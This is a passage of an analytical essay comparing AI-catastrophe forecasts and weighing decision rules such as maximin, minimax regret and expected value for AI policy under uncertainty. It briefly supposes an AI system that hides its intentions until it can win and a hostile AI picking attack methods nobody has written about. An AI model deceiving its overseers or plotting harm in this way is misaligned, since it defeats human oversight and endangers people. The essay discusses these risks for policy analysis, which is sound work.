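These differences don't explain everything, because superforecasters don't rate every AI risk lower than experts do. The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and superforecasters gave it 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which puts the experts' overall chance of one by then at about 16%.

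This event should be easier to bring about than a catastrophe in the Delphi study, because it requires 50 deaths instead of a million, has the same financial threshold, and can have any AI-related cause. Yet the panel's 16% is lower than the Delphi experts' figures for each of four causes alone: dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), the concentration of power (18.0%) and competition between developers (16.6%).

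One possible explanation is that the panel's question concerned a single event, while the Delphi experts rated the severity of harm over five years and may have added up many small losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, a rate that would exceed $100 billion in under five years. AI isn't responsible for all of it, but an expert who added up losses could reasonably call $100 billion likely without expecting a single disaster of that size. The Delphi experts could also count harms that kill nobody and can't be priced, such as the global collapse of democracy, which the panel's question excluded.

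The studies also summarise answers differently. The panel's figures are medians and the Delphi figures are means, which can be much higher than medians, as the dispute over Bates's estimate showed. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of outcomes at the catastrophic end of the scale, so their medians may well have been lower than the reported means.

Who took part probably matters as well. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have selected people who were especially concerned, and that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting. The panel, by contrast, includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Specialists in a particular danger may know more about it than the panel members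 do, or may have chosen the subject because they were already alarmed.

The Delphi study's scale may have inflated the figures too. Experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea might give each level 20, which is close to the highest averages in the study. Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates tend to be biased towards an even split between the categories they are shown. This might explain why experts gave even the least alarming of the 24 risks, which include unequal performance across groups and exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after precautions. An expert asked only for the probability that offensive content would cause a million deaths or something equally bad would probably have given a much smaller number.

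Adding the Delphi figures together would also be a mistake, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves warned against combining them. The categories overlap, so an attack with a biological weapon designed by AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe within five years about 85% likely, but if the risks always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest Delphi figure, 21.5%.

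Allowing for their different definitions, the two studies conflict little about disasters that kill a large part of humanity, because the Delphi experts gave no separate figure for those. The studies do seem to disagree about how likely AI is to cause a large disaster on a more familiar scale in the next few years. Researchers could find out how much of that disagreement is real by asking both groups the same question in the same format. Events may settle part of it sooner, since the 16% chance by 2031 is one of the few forecasts in this debate that today's forecasters can expect to see tested.

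## Deciding when no probability is agreed

Better questions may reduce forecasters' disagreement, but governments have to make decisions about AI before it is resolved. American agencies need a cost-benefit analysis for every significant rule, and Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes uncertain catastrophes as a blind spot of that system. Analysts know what to do when they can assign a harm a probability with reasonable confidence, but when they can't, decision theorists disagree about which of several rules to use.

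An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose society can go ahead with advanced AI now or take a precaution first, such as a long period of testing. Going ahead is worth 10 if it succeeds and −1000 if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability p. Forecasters agree only that p lies between 0.1% and 10%. The precaution delays the benefits, so success is worth 8 instead of 10, but it halves p. The expected values are

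go ahead: 10(1 − p) − 1000p = 10 − 1010p

precaution: 8(1 − p/2) − 1000(p/2) = 8 − 504p.

The precaution is better when 506p is more than 2, so when p is above about 0.4%.

| | Value if p is 0.1% | Value if p is 10% | Lowest expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 9.0 | −91.0 | −91.0 | 48.6 |
| Precaution | 7.5 | −42.4 | −42.4 | 1.5 |

Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% should go ahead, and someone who believes it is 1% should take the precaution, so the range doesn't settle the decision. Averaging over the range favours the precaution, giving a probability of about 5% if every value is treated as equally likely and about 2% if every tenfold step is. But nothing the forecasters know supports either average. Assigning 50% to any claim one knows nothing about has the same problem.

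### Worst cases, regrets and good enough results

The simplest form of maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't help here, because both options can end in catastrophe and tie at −1000. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, applied the rule to a set of probabilities instead. A person has a set C of probabilities, calculates an option's expected utility under each one, and keeps the lowest:

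value of an option = minimum, over every P in C, of its expected utility under P.

She then chooses the option with the highest minimum, which in the example is the precaution, at −42.4 compared with −91 for the alternative. The rule also produces the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn, because people who follow it judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, started from postulates about preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if following the rule. They weakened the postulate that Ellsberg's subjects break. In their version, combining two options with the same third option has to preserve their ranking only if the third has a guaranteed value. They also assumed that people like to hedge. A coin toss that decides between a bet on black and a bet on yellow wins a third of the time whatever the urn contains, so it removes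 the ambiguity. But the theorem derives the set C from a person's preferences, so it can't be used to check whether 0.1% to 10% is the right range for AI.

One proposal is to build society's set of probabilities from its members' differing estimates. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* assumes that each person has a single probability and that society uses maximin. Under conditions meant to respect unanimous preferences, society's set can contain only weighted averages of its members' probabilities. If everyone's estimate of the risk lies between 0.1% and 10%, the set can't include 30%. But if someone whose estimate is 50% joins, and society's set includes that estimate, it alone determines the lowest expected value.

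Maximin depends only on the pessimistic end of the range. It would give the same choice if researchers proved that p could be one in a billion, as long as they couldn't rule out 10%. Minimax regret uses both ends. Savage proposed it in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has since argued for it in public policy. An option's regret at a given p is how far it falls short of the best option at that p, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 48.6 for going ahead and only 1.5 for the precaution, so the rule selects the precaution.

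Manski has also used the rule to argue for diversification. A health service that doesn't know which of two drugs is better can give each to some of its patients, which limits how badly it can go wrong. Society can't diversify against extinction in this way, because developing advanced AI in half the world would endanger the other half too. Adding an option nobody would pick can also reverse the rule's ranking of two others, because the rule judges each option by how far its outcome could fall short of the best one available.

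Robust satisficing sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option that achieves it over the widest range of probabilities. If society wants an expected value of at least 0, going ahead is good enough for any p up to 1.0% and the precaution for any p up to 1.6%, so the precaution is more robust. If society wants at least 7.5, going ahead is good enough up to about 0.25% and the precaution only up to 0.1%. The choice switches when the required expected value is 6. The rule suits decision-makers who know which losses they must avoid, such as a city deciding how high to build a flood wall. It is less useful for AI, because people who disagree about p also tend to disagree about what would be good enough.

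### When the precaution is dangerous too

So far the precaution's only drawback has been that it makes success less valuable. Suppose society could also ban AI permanently, with a guaranteed value of 0. Under maximin, society would then choose the ban, because 0 is better than −42.4. It would also choose the ban under minimax regret. Cowen's argument that standing still is not an option in effect denies that any choice has a guaranteed value.

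The precaution might also cause a catastrophe. A testing period could let a less careful rival build the technology first, or leave the most powerful systems with a few people who abuse them. Let this extra risk be q, between 0 and 5%. If the two risks add together, the precaution's expected value is 8 − 1008(p/2 + q). In the worst case, it now has the same 10% chance of catastrophe as going ahead and a smaller benefit if it succeeds, so its expected value is −92.8, against −91 for going ahead. Going ahead is therefore now narrowly better under maximin. It is also better under minimax regret, because its largest regret is still 48.6, while the precaution's is now 51.9.

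Small changes in the assumptions reverse maximin's new choice, and nobody can defend an estimate of AI risk precise enough to rule them out. If the two dangers are independent, their combined chance is at most 9.75%, and maximin still selects the precaution, with a worst case of −90.3. It also selects the precaution if q can't exceed 4.8%, or if p might be 11%.

People on both sides of the AI debate appeal to caution. Some want to halt AI because it might kill everyone, and others want to hurry because a hostile government might get it first. The example suggests that caution alone can't decide between them when both courses could end in catastrophe. Under maximin, whichever side imagines the worse disaster from the other's policy wins, even if it has little evidence. Expected value is more useful because it compares the risk a precaution removes with the risk it adds. In the example, the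 precaution is worthwhile if it removes about 0.2 percentage points more risk than it adds, whatever the total risk. Supporters and opponents of a pause should therefore each estimate the danger their own policy would create.

### Sunstein's limited case for maximin

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein once ran the White House office that reviews agencies' cost-benefit analyses. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he called the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he made an exception for Knightian uncertainty. He developed that exception in *We simply do not know* (Sunstein, 2024), which uses AI as one of its examples.

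The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, made sense when people can't assign probabilities, care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options. All three conditions had to hold together. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied this to environmental policy, using the example of a choice between option A, which leads to either getting 100 dollars or being shot, and option B, which leads to either getting 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, most people would take B. Gardiner added that the threat has to be credible, because otherwise anyone could block any policy by inventing a disaster.

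Critics object that the rule is trivial under these conditions, since people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein accepts that real policies seldom require so little sacrifice. He says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, the same gains that justify high risks in some versions of Jones's model. He therefore drops the requirement that people care little about gains, and asks how much worse the worst case is and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6. Maximin selects the first, which is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if that difference is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 matters a lot.

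Another objection is that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, since it means giving up a great gain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes a known probability, which people lack under Knightian uncertainty. He concedes that it has some force if they know that every probability in the range is small. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version handles such cases better. If p lay between 0.01% and 0.1%, their rule would favor going ahead, because that has the higher expected value even at 0.1%.

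The economist Milton Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal probabilities for everything. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. He asks whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a forced bet as evidence about the world, but it doesn't answer the rationalists' more modest claim that people who must choose should at least know what their choice assumes.

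Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can usually give a range for a probability, such as 1% to 5%, and then they may not need maximin. They can use break-even analysis instead. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having whatever the probabilities within that range. In the AI example the break-even point is a p of 0.4%, so the method would work if everyone agreed that p was above 1%. It fails because the range for p includes values above and below 0.4%.

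He also warns against applying maximin to one danger at a time. A society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for a very bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening. Still, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and it would be imprudent to wait for more information. He writes that these measures would let people sleep better at night, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

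That seems right for precautions whose only downside is expense or delay. In the original example, taking the precaution unnecessarily loses at most 1.5, so perfect knowledge of p would be worth no more than that to someone who would otherwise take it. But if the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe, taking it wrongly could do far more harm, so learning more about both dangers becomes much more valuable. His argument therefore supports testing and security work more strongly than it supports a ban or a race.

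### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made another argument for precaution, about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. He kept expected value but argued that ignorance itself makes the expected loss enormous. A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman argued that people who estimate an unfamiliar danger from few observations should expect such a tail, because they can't rule out that the world is far more variable than it has looked so far.

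The theorem compares how fast disasters become less likely as they get worse with how fast an extra dollar gains value as people get poorer. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. The table shows the value of an extra dollar after each fall in consumption, multiplied by the chance of that fall, for a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution.

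| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance (fat tail) | Product | Chance (thin tail) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| a hundredth | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 1 |
| a thousandth | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

With the thin tail, the products shrink and their sum settles at about 11. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the sum grows without bound. An extra dollar that is certain to reach the future would then have infinite expected value today, and society should give up almost everything else to provide one. Weitzman didn't recommend that sacrifice. He pointed out that analysts can get a finite answer by capping how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

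William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and an extra dollar must become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Someone with such preferences would pay almost any price to avoid a negligible chance of ruin, and people don't behave that way. He also stressed that governments can learn as the climate changes and act before the worst happens. His point about preferences applies equally to AI, but his point about learning is weaker there because a system that hides its intentions until it can win might leave no time to respond.

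Extinction in the AI example is assigned a finite value of −1000, but Weitzman's worry about the limit remains. If extinction is worth −100, the precaution is better only when p is above 3.6%. If it is worth −10,000, the break-even point falls to 0.04%, below the whole range of p, and every forecaster should favour the precaution. A government could therefore decide without narrowing p, by choosing how much weight to give future generations. This no longer works if the precaution has its own catastrophic risk, q. Treating extinction as worse then increases the expected loss both with and without the precaution, and the answer depends on whether p/2 is larger than q.

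### When a range ranks nothing

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways people can be clueless about the distant effects of their actions. Helping an old woman across a road slightly delays the traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually which people are born. Those effects may be huge, but there is no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so it seems safe to ignore them. Other cases are harder because there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones. Handing out malaria nets saves children and also affects population growth, which might help or harm later generations in ways that people can argue about but cannot combine into an overall estimate. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. AI policy looks like a clear example, since there are serious arguments for and against both a pause and a race.

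The philosopher Andreas Mogensen combined this idea with ranges of probability. Under a permissive rule called maximality, an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. In the AI example, it is acceptable either to go ahead or to take the precaution. Mogensen argued that if people take remote effects seriously and admit their uncertainty about them, it may likewise be acceptable either to donate to fight malaria or to donate to grant wishes to sick children. He saw this as a problem for effective altruists who are confident that one is much better than the other.

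Anthony DiGiovanni extends the problem to unawareness, where people haven't thought of many possible outcomes or understand them only vaguely. Suppose the precaution has effects nobody has imagined that could raise or lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That change is worth about 10 either way, five times the 2 that the precaution takes off the value of success. DiGiovanni argues that someone who gives equal weight to all consequences often has no basis for ranking one action above another, including efforts to reduce the risk from AI.

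The conclusion applies to doing nothing as much as to acting, so it can't be a reason to leave AI alone. It also doesn't make every option acceptable, because a precaution that lowers the payoff by 2 and leaves p unchanged is worse than going ahead, whatever p is. Where maximality gives no guidance, people can still decide by the effects they can foresee, as Cowen does.

Very wide ranges can also lead people to turn down obvious gains. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined someone whose probability for an event runs from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and another wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both earns a certain $5. Yet if the bets are offered separately, she may refuse both under maximality and must refuse both under maximin. She can avoid this by considering the bets together, but governments often consider policies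 one at a time.

How far to accept cluelessness depends on whether people may use judgment to narrow a range of probabilities. If the range must include every probability the evidence doesn't exclude, they can rank very few options. They can rank many more if a forecaster may dismiss 90% as silly without proof, but then they have to trust her judgment. The forecasting tournaments give some support for trusting such judgments over a year or two, but very little over decades.

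### Joining scenarios to numbers

Some researchers would rather improve the range of estimates than argue over how to use it. Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeating process in which one organisation writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and experienced underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisation then adds the results to its running total of expected losses, publishes the story, and begins another. In one of their example stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars.

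The mathematics comes from insurance. If an event happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. Suppose underwriters think one scenario would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $50 billion, and another once in 200 years and cost $2 billion. Together they add $60 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who studies only past events, and has a 40% chance of thinking of each scenario unaided, will on average count $24 million of this and miss the other $36 million.

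Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to guard against panic as well as complacency. A vivid story may frighten its own author, while a sceptical underwriter gives it a very low probability. Detailed stories also show where someone could have intervened. In the subway case, if security agencies had noticed the attacker's questions to the AI, they could have watched the laboratories he needed.

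Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge large gaps. Their total excludes events that nobody imagines. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, though one successful attack may prompt others and a failed power grid can cause many other failures. They suggest keeping some stories secret because a hostile AI system might deliberately choose a method that people hadn't written about. They also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which is a strong assumption about events that have never happened. If underwriters consistently exaggerate small probabilities, adding stories will only increase the exaggeration. The model also assumes that policymakers care only about expected losses, so it leaves open what a more cautious government should do. Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless reject the crudest form of maximin, saying that a story about the end of the world isn't enough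 to justify the strictest possible regulation.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues also argued for combining scenarios with estimates in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, published the same month (December 2025). They complain that AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, which is a source of risk but not a measure of harm. They studied five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilities with some absolute requirements. A reactor, for example, might have to survive a specified accident however unlikely it is. Such requirements apply maximin only to dangers that society has decided it won't accept. Touzet and colleagues would like the same for AI, but nobody can yet give hard guarantees about systems whose inner workings their own developers don't understand. They sketch an arrangement in which developers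 model the risks, independent experts check the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a limit on acceptable risk, which they leave to policymakers to set.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and describes progress in modeling AI risk. One method, by Malcolm Murray and others, divides an attack into steps and asks experts how much an AI system would improve an attacker's chances at each. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from their answers to estimate a range of yearly damage. Another method uses a network of causes and effects to estimate whether a threat has crossed a limit. Because experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers have tried asking language models to play their role. Jackson and colleagues find this promising but point out that it is circular to rely on AI systems to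 judge the danger from AI systems.

Most of these models treat the steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Ignoring such links can make the total far too low, and the same can happen when someone splits a p(doom) into steps. But accounting for every link soon becomes unmanageable, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten form forty-five.

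There are no past AI catastrophes to check a whole model against, but researchers can test parts of one. For instance, they can give novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much better they do. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the damage but the same safeguard ranks first in all of them, a government can act on the ranking. This is the logic of maximality, and it requires much less agreement than settling on a p(doom). In the original AI example, the precaution is the better choice in models where p is 0.5%, 2% or 10%. The modellers would need to examine how a safeguard could backfire as carefully as they examine the attack it is meant to stop.

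The workshop concluded that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because modellers can study only some of the ways AI could cause harm. If the carefully modelled scenarios alone bring p to 0.5%, they justify a precaution with a break-even point of 0.4%, whatever the modellers have left out, provided the precaution adds no danger of its own. If they bring p only to 0.1%, the government has learned very little about whether to take the precaution.
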